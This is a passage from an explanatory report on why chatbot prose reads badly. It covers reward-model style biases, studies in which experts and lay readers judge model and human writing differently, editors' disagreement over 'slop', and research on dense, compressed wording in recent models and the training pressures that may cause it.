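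Users sometimes ask for a tone that would otherwise seem like a fault. In Arena's data, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 per cent of the time. Arena says this is probably because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them and prefer the one that does.

The disagreement is about how much of the advantage of longer answers comes from useful content. In the T and W example, W's answers are one unit longer on average, which is worth 0.24 in the regression. If none of that 0.24 reflects useful content, T's lead of 0.20 is correct. If about five sixths of it does, the two models are level, and if all of it does, the original ranking is correct. The 200 votes are consistent with all three cases.

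Experiments that change only the style can narrow the range, and LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run such randomised trials. In the small experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people usually rejected artificially lengthened answers but chose more structured ones. On that evidence, correcting for lists removes something people want, and longer answers deserve extra credit only for the content that usually comes with the length.

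Reward models can favour style even where voters do not. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, collected Arena votes in which the voter rejected the response that had the advantage in style. Five reward models agreed with the voters on only 20 to 51 per cent of these votes, so training a language model with such a reward model could add style that these voters had turned down.

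## Do readers find the resulting prose worse?

In blind comparisons of short passages, readers without literary training tend to choose a chatbot's version over a person's, while serious writers and editors tend to choose the person's. Most of these studies paid people to compare texts, so their participants resemble raters more than people reading for their own purposes. Few studies have measured whether readers take longer to read model prose or understand less of it.

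### What professional writers change

Chatbot prose looks worst when skilled writers edit it line by line. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) used LAMP, a collection of 1,282 paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction that language models drafted and expert writers edited. The experts made about eight edits per paragraph. They removed clichés and ornate phrases, rewrote clumsy sentences, cut repetition and deleted explanations of things the reader could infer.

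A reward model learns more from an edit than from a vote, because an edit shows which words were at fault. When a rater has to choose between two answers full of clichés, the reward model learns nothing from the choice about the faults they share.

Language models seem poor at noticing these faults. In one example, a model compared a passage by Annie Ernaux, the 2022 Nobel laureate in literature, with a model-written version. Ernaux describes a dinner in Tours where the staff treated her and her father with contempt. The model-written version states the theme outright in the phrase "the precise moment when social class became visible to me". The judging model preferred that version and praised its concision and emotional depth.

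To test such judgements more widely, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu assembled the Writing Quality benchmark, which has 4,729 pairs of texts from five sources. Experts judged the pairs from four sources, and the verdicts for the fifth come from public votes on Arena. They also trained their own reward models on LAMP. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each judge agreed with the human verdict. Guessing would score 50.

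| Pairs | GPT-4o | o3 | Skywork reward model | Pangram (AI detector) | Reward model trained on edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror: person against model | 7.5 | 67.7 | 90.3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Art or Artifice: long texts | 56.2 | 85.4 | 68.1 | 72.6 | 80.6 |
| LAMP: drafts and edited versions | 37.8 | 41.4 | 54.2 | 56.5 | 72.6 |
| Style Mimic: person against person | 47.7 | 67.5 | 34.0 | 47.3 | 67.3 |
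| Arena: model against model, public votes | 55.4 | 59.6 | 55.8 | 48.4 | 51.0 |
| Average | 40.9 | 64.3 | 60.5 | 65.0 | 74.3 |

GPT-4o preferred the model's text in more than nine out of ten Synthetic Mirror pairs. On LAMP, both GPT-4o and o3 did worse than chance at picking the version that experts preferred. In Heilig's tests, OpenAI's models also rated nonsense above plain sentences.

The 74.3 per cent average makes the specially trained reward model look better than it is. Pangram only estimates whether a machine wrote a text, yet it got every Synthetic Mirror pair right, so a judge only needs to recognise machine writing to get them right. Without those pairs, the trained model averages 67.9 per cent and o3 averages 63.5. The trained model's clearest advantage is on LAMP, which resembles its training data.

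The reward model had learned what professional writers correct, but it predicted Arena visitors' votes no better than chance. Some of this may be noise in the votes, since no judge in the table reached 60 per cent. But the result suggests that a developer who trains a model to win votes can't expect it to write as a skilled editor would want.

The researchers then checked the trained reward model against new human judgements. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Versions of the same models, fine-tuned on the LAMP edits, produced 20 revisions of each draft, and the reward model discarded any that it scored below the draft. For each task, nine professional writers ranked the draft, a random surviving revision and the highest-scoring revision without knowing which was which. The highest-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, against 2.09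 for the random one and 2.26 for the draft.

The writers agreed with the reward model in 66 per cent of comparisons. A single writer agreed with it 55 per cent of the time when two scores differed by half a point or less, and 80 per cent of the time when they differed by more than three points. So the model is more useful for rejecting clearly bad prose than for choosing between similar drafts.

### Skilled and ordinary readers choose differently

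The nine writers compared only model texts. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) compared models with ordinary people instead of prize-winning authors. The researchers asked 60 people and 60 models to write stories of up to five sentences that included three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". They kept 431 stories after removing those of unsuitable length.

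Two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience served as the expert judges and rated every story. Another 96 people without such experience rated 273 of the stories, at five ratings per story. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 served as LLM judges. The creativity ratings below are on a scale of one to five.

| Judges | Stories by people | Stories by models |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
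| Non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| LLM judges | 2.41 | 4.26 |

The non-experts rated the models' stories more than a point higher for creativity, while the experts rated them more than a point lower. The non-experts also rated the models' stories as more effective, so their preference extended beyond creativity.

To see what drove the ratings, Ismayilzada and colleagues regressed them on measurable features of the stories. For non-experts and LLM judges, the strongest positive predictor was the number of different words in a story. That number rises with length, and the models wrote longer stories. It did not significantly predict experts' ratings. Experts rated stories higher when their meaning was further from that of the other stories on the same three words, while non-experts and LLM judges rated such stories lower.

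When asked how they told the models' stories from the people's, the non-experts mentioned "lots of pointless adjectives" and called the models' stories verbose and hard to read. They correctly guessed whether a model or a person had written a story 81 per cent of the time, but still rated the models' stories higher. Readers can apparently recognise a habit as a sign of machine writing without rating the text lower for it.

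Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, found a similar split with more accomplished writing. Graduates of leading American creative writing programmes and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. Then 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared the passages in pairs without knowing who wrote them. The trained writers included those who wrote the human passages, but none judged their own work.

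The researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of each of 30 authors and repeated the comparison. The published odds ratios correspond to these shares of choices in favour of the model's passage:

| Model passage | Trained writers, quality | General readers, quality | Trained writers, closeness to author's style | General readers, closeness to author's style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
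| From a prompted chatbot | 27% | 57% | 29% | 51% |
| From a model fine-tuned on the author | 58% | 70% | 74% | 80% |

General readers mildly preferred the prompted chatbots' writing, choosing it 57 per cent of the time, whereas trained writers chose the human passage nearly three times out of four. The general readers also hardly agreed about quality, with a kappa of 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers. Many general readers could therefore dislike the chatbots' prose even though the group mildly preferred it overall.

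Fine-tuning changed the result even for trained writers, so they don't object to everything a model writes. Pangram classified 97 per cent of the prompted passages as machine-written but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. Among prompted passages, trained writers were less likely to choose those that Pangram rated as more machine-like. Measured features of style, chiefly the density of clichés, accounted for only about 16 per cent of that effect, so most of it came from something the researchers did not measure. After fine-tuning, the contribution of those features was negligible. Fine-tuning also taught the model much more about each author than a prompt could, so removing mannerisms may not be the only reason its prose improved.

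A *New York Times* quiz with a much larger audience had a similar result. According to SmarterX, 54 per cent of more than 86,000 people preferred AI passages to those by published authors. The quiz had only five pairs of passages. *Problems with AI prose* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 was given each human excerpt and wrote its own version "using its own voice". Quiz takers split evenly on an excerpt from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian*.

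The quiz is weak evidence about writing in general, because the human author had already supplied the scene and events. FlowingData (2026) points out that short, isolated passages don't require sustained coherence, and expects human writers to do better in longer ones. In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, Read calls the quiz "a deeply defective experiment" but doubts that anyone would deny its general finding, that most people probably think well-prompted AI writing reads better.

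### How well can a reward model predict readers' choices?

Users of the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts read for pleasure, unlike participants in quizzes and paid comparisons, who read texts they didn't seek out. Users post stories in reply to a prompt, and others upvote the ones they like. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) turned these votes into 43,827 pairs of stories for training and 2,480 for testing.

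Earlier stories have more time to collect upvotes, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the more popular story was also the later one. They also required at least ten upvotes for every story and a clear difference between the two totals. The longer story still won in 65 per cent of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. When they skipped this step, the reward model they trained gave the longer story a much higher score in most cases.

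Readers' choices are partly predictable. On the balanced test, the best LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with readers on 73 per cent of pairs, and a trained reward model with 8 billion parameters agreed on 78 per cent. Training another model to write out its reasoning before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72 per cent. The researchers read 50 pairs and found that winning stories often had a twist or a good joke, while losing ones felt dry or confusing.

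Predictions were much weaker for text that models wrote. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the trained reward model scored them. When 46 crowd workers compared the highest- and lowest-scoring stories from each set, they chose the higher-scoring one only 56.4 per cent of the time. With so many stories in each set, the difference between the two should have been easy to see if the scores captured what these workers liked.

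One reason may be that the reward model was trained on stories posted before 2023, almost all presumably written by people. It had little chance to learn which chatbot habits readers dislike. On the Writing Quality benchmark, it scored 67 per cent on pairs of human passages, matching the model trained on experts' edits, but only 48 per cent on LAMP and 50 per cent on Synthetic Mirror. A reward model can learn much about which human stories people enjoy and still miss the faults that editors find in model prose.

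### Editors disagree about "slop"

If skilled readers are the better judges, a developer might ask them to label bad prose and train a model to avoid it. That would require them to agree on what is bad. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, first asked 19 people who work in writing, journalism, linguistics, language technology and philosophy to define "slop". They sorted the definitions into three themes:

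- the usefulness of the information, meaning how relevant the text is and how much it contains for its length;
- the quality of the information, meaning its accuracy and any bias;
- the quality of the style, including repetition, coherence, wordiness and tone.

Nine of the 19 mentioned irrelevance, seven repetition and seven factual errors. Only five mentioned wordiness, and one mentioned needlessly complex words.

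Three professional copy-editors then labelled news articles and short answers to search queries. They judged whether each text was slop overall, then highlighted the faulty passages and named the faults. On the 55 texts that all three read, the editors agreed about whether a text was slop about as often as they would by chance. The kappa values for the three pairs of editors were −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. Another statistic, which adjusts for most texts not being slop, ranged from 0.07 to 0.21.

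The editors agreed more about where the faults were. Between 64 and 80 per cent of one editor's highlights overlapped with another's, though these figures aren't corrected for chance. Texts with more highlights were also more likely to be labelled "slop". So the editors seem to notice many of the same passages but differ over how many faults make a text bad. Three LLM judges given the same guide hardly agreed with the editors, and called only 3 to 8 per cent of the texts slop, compared with about 35 per cent for the editors.

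Low agreement between editors affects training differently depending on its cause. If editors share a standard but apply it carelessly, a developer can compensate by averaging more labels. An editor who matches the standard only 55 per cent of the time is nearly useless alone, but the majority verdict of 100 such editors, judging independently, would match it about 84 per cent of the time. Collecting 100 labels per text is expensive, however.

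If the editors have different tastes, averaging doesn't help. Suppose 60 per cent of readers consistently prefer answers that end with a summary and 40 per cent prefer answers without one. The Bradley–Terry model represents this as a difference in score of $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. If the starting model adds a summary half the time, the exact solution with $\beta = 0.1$ raises the share to

$$\frac{1.5^{10}}{1 + 1.5^{10}} \approx 98\%$$

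Two readers in five would then get the ending they dislike almost every time.

Tastes seem to vary among people who vote on chatbots. Roongta and colleagues cite a study by Garbacea and colleagues that calculated a separate chatbot ranking for each of 115 arena voters. The average correlation between a voter's ranking and the overall ranking was only 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry method but 0.43 with another rating method, so some of the apparent disagreement comes from estimating a ranking from one person's votes.

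Labels for particular passages look more promising than labels for whole texts, since the editors overlapped more on passages. The LAMP edits are passage labels, and the nine writers' rankings show that a model can learn something useful from those edits. A developer could also train on narrower questions that depend less on taste, such as whether a sentence repeats the one before it.

### Does the prose take more effort to read?

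A reader may like a text but still find it slow to read or learn little from it. Researchers have rarely tested whether this happens with ordinary chatbot prose. Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) write in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* that, to their knowledge, nobody had systematically compared reading times for human texts and model rewrites of them.

For their own comparison, they trained a model on recordings of people's eye movements to predict how long a reader would spend on each word. They then had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite 496 news articles, with instructions to keep all the facts and add none.

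| | Human articles | Model rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 511 words | 496 words |
| Predicted time per word | 229.9 milliseconds | 233.4 milliseconds |
| Predicted total time | 117.1 seconds | 115.6 seconds |

The rewrites used longer and rarer words, which raised the predicted reading time per word by about 1.6 per cent, but they were short enough to cut the predicted total by a second and a half. Both effects are small, and the prediction model's typical error was 15 to 16 milliseconds per word, over four times the predicted difference between the two kinds of text. Averaging over 496 articles reduces random error but would not remove a consistent error on model prose, and the researchers had tested the predictions only on human writing.

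The instructions also ruled out the padding that people complain about. At 233 milliseconds a word, 300 unnecessary words would add 70 seconds of reading, whereas the longer and rarer words in these rewrites add less than two seconds per article. Chatbots that waste readers' time probably do so mainly by writing too much. Reading time also doesn't measure whether anyone understood the article.

*Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation* (2026) tracked readers' eye movements, including those of people reading in a second language. But it compared stories a model generated to be easier or harder to read, so it doesn't show how model prose compares with human prose.

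Researchers have tested comprehension mainly on text that models wrote to be simple. In *Translating Legalese* (2023), 120 people read summaries of US Supreme Court decisions, then answered questions. Legal professionals wrote some of the summaries, and GPT-4 wrote the others for twelve- and thirteen-year-olds. *ReLay* (2026) uses comprehension questions to study plain-language summaries of medical research, including some that a model adapts to the reader. These studies show how to measure understanding, but they don't measure what people take away from a chatbot's default answers.

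There is also little direct evidence on what length readers prefer. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites earlier research which found that users often prefer short answers when a question is simple. Its own benchmark measures how far a model's answer exceeds the shortest sufficient one, not how long readers wanted it to be. Votes for longer answers don't settle the matter either, because participants in the controlled test by Bharadwaj and colleagues usually rejected answers that were longer but had no added content.

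### Are readers tired of the same mannerisms?

In July 2026 an OpenAI employee suggested another explanation for the complaints, which is that the prose is adequate but readers are tired of the same mannerisms. On this exposure hypothesis, a "not X but Y" sentence is harmless the first time but becomes irritating after a reader has seen hundreds of them.

If the hypothesis is right, people who use chatbots heavily should dislike the prose more than people who rarely see it. A reader who has just read fifty similar texts should rate the same text lower than a reader who hasn't. Readers should also give lower ratings to a human author who happens to use the same mannerisms. And if a developer replaced one overused phrase with another, complaints should fall for a while and then return.

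Blind tests in which readers prefer model text fit the hypothesis well. Each participant in the *New York Times* quiz saw five model passages, too few for a pattern to become tiresome. Someone who likes one such passage may still be sick of the style after a year of using a chatbot at work.

Language models do repeat themselves, as the hypothesis requires. Roongta and colleagues found that all eighteen models they tested reused openings when answering the same task several times, though only Mistral Large did so nearly every time. In the short-story experiment, the phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the models' stories, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the stories written by people.

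In that experiment, the effects of exposure could easily be mistaken for expertise. The two experts read all 431 stories, so they met that phrase repeatedly. The non-experts rated about 14 stories each and would have met it roughly once on average. The experts preferred stories unlike the others, as one would expect of people who had read hundreds on the same few themes. Their training may explain the preference instead, but the study can't separate the two explanations. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same number of stories.

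Repeated exposure can explain only some of editors' objections. It can explain the objection to clichés, which are phrases worn out through repetition. But a sentence that repeats the previous one, or explains what the reader has already understood, wastes time even on first reading. The participants who rejected lengthened and jargon-filled answers were also judging single pairs, so they didn't need to see many examples first.

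The hypothesis also seems to conflict with the finding behind typicality bias, that repeated exposure makes people like things more. They could both be true if liking rises over the first few encounters and falls after many. None of the studies of model prose described here has tested for this pattern.

A rival explanation is that readers dislike the idea of machine writing, whatever its style. Researchers at the University of Michigan (2026) found that people judged creative writing less authentic and less enjoyable when they believed AI had helped, even when the text was identical. A familiar mannerism such as "delve" could have the same effect. Readers may think less of the text because the word suggests that a chatbot wrote it, rather than because they find the word tiresome. The non-experts in the short-story study are a partial counterexample, since they usually recognised the models'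 stories and rated them higher anyway.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by choosing an unfamiliar mannerism that nobody yet associates with AI and varying how often people see it before they judge a text. If ratings fell as exposure increased, repetition alone would be enough to irritate readers. Ordinary preference training would be poorly suited to fixing this, because raters compare only a few answers at a time, and a phrase that becomes tiresome over many answers would seem harmless in each comparison.

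## Why do readers now complain of dense prose as well as wordy prose?

More recently, readers have complained that model prose packs too much into each sentence. Human feedback is an unlikely cause, because it tends to make answers longer. At a developer event in January 2026, Sam Altman took a question about users who found GPT-5.2's writing "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. "I think we just screwed that up," he replied, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and sometimes neglects one thing while working on another. He hoped later GPT-5 models would write much better than GPT-4.5.

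Altman was describing neglect, but Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) propose a more specific cause. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* argues that training on mathematics, code and reasoning rewards a model for getting the right answer in few tokens, and that nothing in that training checks whether a person can follow the wording. If they are right, work on a model's reasoning can make its prose harder to read even when the developer puts as much effort into writing as before.

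### Compressed English

Complaints about dense prose are common among people who work with coding agents, models that edit and run software for a user. Some of them call the agents' style "Claudish", after Anthropic's Claude. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng describes it as very short statements about complicated relationships, written in compact technical vocabulary such as "gated on" and "load-bearing". Deng built a translator for it, and his posts about the tool drew over a million views on X.

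Deng noticed that most of the words already existed in some technical field. Claude can combine vocabulary from many fields, and few readers know all of those fields. Deng also says people who get used to the style understand it at once. So repeated exposure may make dense prose easier to read, even if it makes verbal tics more tiresome.

The newer models also draw complaints about things other than density. In *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*, Wilkins quotes a reviewer who found GPT-5.2's tone flatter and its translations worse than before.

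Clark and colleagues looked for features that earlier experiments had linked to difficulty in reading. The examples below come from the models they tested.

| Feature | Example | Source of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Object relative clause without "that" | "a first name he'd never hear anyone use" | The object comes before its verb, and no word marks the start of the clause |
| Three or more stacked nouns | "a horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader has to work out which nouns belong together |
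| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | The reader may first take the word for a noun |
| Inanimate subject with an animate verb | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | The verb normally needs a person or an animal |
| Long dependency | "A cat who can always get up and away is a much calmer cat" | The reader has to remember the subject until the main clause resumes |
| Rare word combination | "verified red" | The second word is hard to predict |

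Two of the researchers' seven measures cover rare combinations. One counts word pairs that never occur in a reference collection, and the other calculates how predictable each word is from the two before it. The researchers adjusted for sentence length when measuring long dependencies, since long sentences have more room for them.

Most of these features also save words. "Calendar it" is shorter than "put it in your calendar", and dropping an optional "that" saves a token. People tend to keep "that" when the words after it are hard to predict, which spreads the information out and gives the reader a little more time. If a model drops it everywhere, readers lose that extra time.

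A single instance of a feature is often harmless, and the counts include harmless instances along with the ones that make a reader stop. For example, one of the models wrote to a school principal about "the cell phone policy you are considering", which would look natural in anyone's letter.

### Fourteen models in three settings

Nine of the fourteen models were recent: four versions of Claude, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models, namely the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and the base, instruct and reasoning versions of OLMo 3 7B.

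Clark and colleagues collected text from them in three settings:

- 120 chats of up to twelve turns, on subjects such as learning the guitar at forty or getting a first dog;
- 45 coding sessions, in which a model looked for bugs in a real software project, fixed them and answered the owner's questions;
- 980 essays on seven school assignments.

Another Claude model played the user in the chats and coding sessions. Only the nine recent models did the coding, and the base models wrote only essays. Each model had ten chats and at most five coding sessions, so one odd conversation can noticeably change its results.

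### Translating the text into Japanese and back

A model might use many stacked nouns only because its subject requires them. To separate wording from meaning, Clark and colleagues used a translation model to translate every sentence into Japanese and back into English. This round trip might turn "this asymmetry bites" into "this asymmetry causes a problem". If a feature becomes rarer after the round trip, the original model could have expressed the same content without it.

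In all three settings, nearly all of the recent models used rare word combinations more often than the translations of their text did. The same was largely true of nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects, and object relatives without "that". Object relatives with "that" became more common after translation, which suggests that the models had been leaving "that" out. The researchers did not correct their significance tests for the number of comparisons, so a single model's result is weak evidence, but these patterns recur across models from four companies.

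In chat and coding, stacked nouns and long dependencies also became rarer after translation. In the essays, only two models' use of stacked nouns changed significantly, and dependencies stayed the same length or grew slightly longer. The researchers speculate that long exchanges encourage compression more than a single essay does.

However, machine translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording, whoever wrote the original. A newspaper columnist's text would probably also have fewer rare word combinations after being translated into Japanese and back, but the researchers translated only the models' text. Japanese also has no equivalent of "that" in relative clauses, so the results for "that" partly depend on how often the translation software adds the word when translating back into English.

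But the translator's habits can't easily explain the differences between models, because the same procedure changed the text of the two Llama models and OLMo's base model only slightly. The recent models must have used more unusual wording to begin with.

### Comparing the models with people

All nine recent models paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally describe living things more often than people did, and they used rare word combinations more often. In conversation, most of the models also put more distance between grammatically linked words, strung more nouns together, and used more relative clauses that leave out "that", as in "the book I read".

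Clark and colleagues have human figures for inanimate subjects and rare word combinations only from essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12, roughly 11 to 18 years old. The researchers kept only the 2,934 essays with the top two marks, but an adult would probably still combine words in more unusual ways than a good twelve-year-old, so the measured gap in rare word pairs may be too large. They also left in the pupils' spelling mistakes, which may make the measured gap too small, because a misspelt word usually forms a pair that never occurs in the reference text.

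For chat, the human text used for comparison is film and television subtitles. They are conversational, but characters in films rarely discuss "brokerage money market funds", as Opus 5 did in one chat. A person giving the same financial advice would need the same four nouns. For coding, the human text comes from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where people explain technical problems to strangers. That is closer to an agent's task, though the agent is reporting on changes it has just made.

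The study didn't time any readers or test their understanding. It infers difficulty from earlier experiments with other sentences, which can't show how much a few extra stacked nouns slow someone down in a real conversation. For one of the fourteen models, GPT-5.6 Terra, eye-movement predictions by Cekini and colleagues give a rough estimate: its rewritten news articles take only 1.6 per cent longer to read per word than the originals. A rewritten news story is an easier case than the eleventh message of a coding session, so the slowdown there could be much greater, but neither study measured it.

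### Does reasoning training make prose denser?

OLMo provides the most direct evidence about training, because its developer publishes several versions of the same model. The changes under round-trip translation grew from the base model to the instruct model and again to the reasoning model, OLMo Think. Think has only 7 billion parameters, but its changes were as large as those of the frontier models, so a model doesn't need to be large to write this way. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta trained on preference data, showed little or no change, so preference training alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce this style.

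It is less clear which part of OLMo's training made the difference. Its developer uses supervised fine-tuning and DPO as well as reinforcement learning, and a model could also learn a dense style by imitating dense examples. All three versions can be compared only on essays, where the effects were smallest, because the base model wrote nothing else. OLMo Think also ran with a different system prompt from the others, because its chat template discarded the one the researchers sent.

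Some of the density predates the reasoning models, since Reinhart and colleagues had already found an excess of nominalisations in GPT-4o's prose. Training on mathematics and code may have made an already noun-heavy style denser.

### What a length penalty does to grammar

To test whether pressure for brevity can change a model's grammar, Clark and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to turn descriptions of events into sentences. One prompt listed the event "mail", the agent "he", the recipient "the kids" and the object "a book". "He mailed the kids a book" and "He mailed a book to the kids" are both correct, but the first is one token shorter. The reward was

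$$R(x,y) = c(x,y)\,f(y) - \lambda\,|y|$$

Here $c$ is 1 if a program finds that the sentence expresses the event correctly and 0 if not, $f$ is set the same way for the sentence's format, $|y|$ is the sentence's length in tokens, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per token. The training data included two constructions with an optional "that", as in "the book (that) the professor wrote" and "knew (that) the answer was wrong".

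The exact solution from the first section predicts the result. If a short version $s$ and a long version $l$ are both correct and differ by $\Delta$ tokens, then

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(s)}{\pi^{*}(l)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(l)}\; e^{\lambda\Delta/\beta}$$

The researchers used penalties of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 per token. With $\beta = 0.04$ and a difference of one token, these multiply the odds of the shorter version by about 1.3, 2.1 and 12. Under the strongest penalty, a model that initially used both versions equally would end up using the shorter one 92 per cent of the time. With no KL penalty ($\beta = 0$), the formula has no solution, and the preference can keep growing throughout training.

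The experiment's results were broadly consistent with this. With the KL penalty, the model's preference for shorter versions rose gradually as the length penalty increased. Without the KL penalty, even the weakest length penalty made the model omit the optional "that" more than 98 per cent of the time, though nobody had told it to be brief or that the word was optional. Human writers include or omit the word depending on context.

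The habit of dropping "that" spread to similar constructions that were not in the training data, "sure (that)" and "so (that)", but hardly any further. Of four unrelated constructions, only one shifted towards the shorter version, from "the roof of the old house" to "the old house's roof", and only in the runs without a KL penalty. The model already nearly always wrote "all the cookies" instead of "all of the cookies", so that construction had little room to change. The model became no more likely to replace "in order to" with "to" or to make a passive sentence active, although either change would nearly always have saved at least two tokens. It seems to have learned to drop "that" and make a few similar cuts, rather than to compress everything it wrote. The experiment didn't test whether a length penalty produces stacked nouns or inanimate subjects.

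The runs without a length penalty are a problem for the wider argument because they were also a form of RLVR, with a program checking correctness. When the KL penalty was removed too, the share of short versions at the end ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the random seed. Verifiable rewards alone did not push the model towards short wording, so the explanation also needs a source of pressure for brevity. Clark and colleagues suggest that this pressure comes from long, expensive contexts, since a model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once. Developers also use length penalties to reduce padding, which might have the same side effect. Whether either explains the prose of Claude or GPT is conjecture, because the researchers could not study those models during training.

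### From Opus 5 to Opus 5.5

Clark and colleagues finished their main round of chats and coding sessions before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and later added the model under the same protocol. It scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, which covered seven measures in each of three settings. In eight of the comparisons, the 95 per cent intervals did not overlap.

Anthropic was aware of the complaint. Oberoi (2026), in *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks*, reports that the company said communication had been a concern for users of Opus 5. On its product page, *Claude Opus 5.5*, Anthropic promises that the new model "leads with what matters, avoids jargon, and follows your writing rules", but doesn't say there what changed in training.

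Anthropic has made similar claims about each major release since. *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) describes that model as writing more clearly than the previous generation, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found both models clearer than their predecessors. Anthropic is describing its own products in each case, and Clark and colleagues' measurements support only the claim about Opus 5.5.

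A separate study of vocabulary also found an improvement. The marketing agency Graphite compared articles by ten models with human articles on 9,974 matched topics. Franzen's *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (2026) reports that a measure of the difference between model and human word use fell from 0.064 for Opus 5 to 0.052 for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 still used 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns at least twice as often as people did. Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) reports that GPT's word choice has been moving further from human writing. More human vocabulary isn't necessarily easier to read, so this is weaker evidence about density than the grammatical comparison.

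*AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026) interprets the Opus result as a sign that readability is a training choice. The result counts against the idea that more capable models must write more densely, because Opus 5.5 also outperformed Opus 5 at coding. It also complicates the argument that saving tokens makes prose dense, because Opus 5.5 uses fewer tokens per task than Opus 5, according to Anthropic, yet its sentences have fewer of the difficult features. However, tokens per task include reasoning and tool use, so this doesn't show that its messages to users became shorter.

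Altman's hope for OpenAI's models is harder to check. Clark and colleagues tested three versions of GPT-5.6 and found the difficult features in all of them, but they didn't test GPT-5.2 or GPT-4.5.

### How an answer can be both wordy and dense

An answer is wordy if it has more words than its content needs. It is dense if readers have to unpack its sentences before they can understand them. The first depends mostly on what the answer includes and repeats, and the second on how each sentence is built, so one answer can have both faults. Suppose someone asks a coding agent why last night's backup failed, and it replies:

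"The backup hit a write-permission gate. The job swallowed the error, so nothing surfaced. Bottom line: the failure was permission-gated, not disk-gated. Let me know if you want the full permission-failure trace."

A plainer reply would be "The backup failed because it no longer had permission to write to that folder, and it didn't report the error." The plain reply takes fourteen words to explain what the agent's first sentence says in six. But the agent's whole reply is longer, at 32 words to 20, because its third sentence repeats the first and rules out a disk fault nobody had suggested, and its fourth offers more detail.

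Cutting the last two sentences would fix only the wordiness, and spelling out "write-permission gate" would fix only the density. A word count or a readability formula could easily miss that the answer has both problems, since its sentences are short and the extra words are spread throughout.

Training could produce both faults at once if it combines a reward model that gives thorough answers higher scores with a penalty on length. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 points per token. A 40-token closing summary then lowers the score by 0.4 points, but training will favour it if the reward model adds 0.5 points because the answer looks complete. An optional "that" lowers the score by only 0.01 points, but training favours leaving it out because the reward model adds nothing for it. The model learns to keep the summary and to shorten the sentences inside it. DeepSeek R1's final stage combined preference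 reward models with verifiable rewards, but there is no direct evidence that this mechanism shaped any commercial model's prose.

Early testers of Opus 5.5 had noticed prose that was both wordy and dense in other models. Oberoi reports that one of them, a software engineer at the financial company Ramp, told Anthropic that "verbose, hard-to-follow output" had been their biggest frustration with frontier models. The coding sessions run by Clark and colleagues suggest that Opus 5 had both faults. Sessions ended early if the model's final replies to the user passed about 8,000 tokens in total, and the only three of the 45 that reached this limit were Opus 5's. Some of the length may have been useful, since a model that finds more bugs has more to report.

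## What reduces these habits, and what do the repairs cost?

Developers can try to reduce these habits by changing the preference data, the reward model, the training run or the finished model. Most published repairs target length, which is easy to measure, and many of them shorten answers. Their side effects are harder to measure. A length penalty can make sentences denser. Under one, Clark and colleagues' small model learned to drop the word "that". A length penalty can also make a model wrong more often, which the usual tests of reward models can't detect.

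### Changing the preference data

The simplest repair is to remove pairs from the training data until longer answers win no more often than shorter ones. Singhal and colleagues found that this worked on one of their datasets and hardly at all on another. A developer can also add counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one answer that differ in a single feature. Zhang and colleagues taught a reward model to favour lists with about one such pair in 700, so a similarly small share might undo a preference.

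The results so far are modest. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned five already trained reward models on a mix of controlled rewrites and ordinary preference data. Average accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, where the faulty answer is the more elaborate one, rose only from 52.5 to 54.5 per cent, and one model's accuracy fell. Editors' corrections are more promising training data, since a reward model trained on them ranked drafts much as professional writers did.

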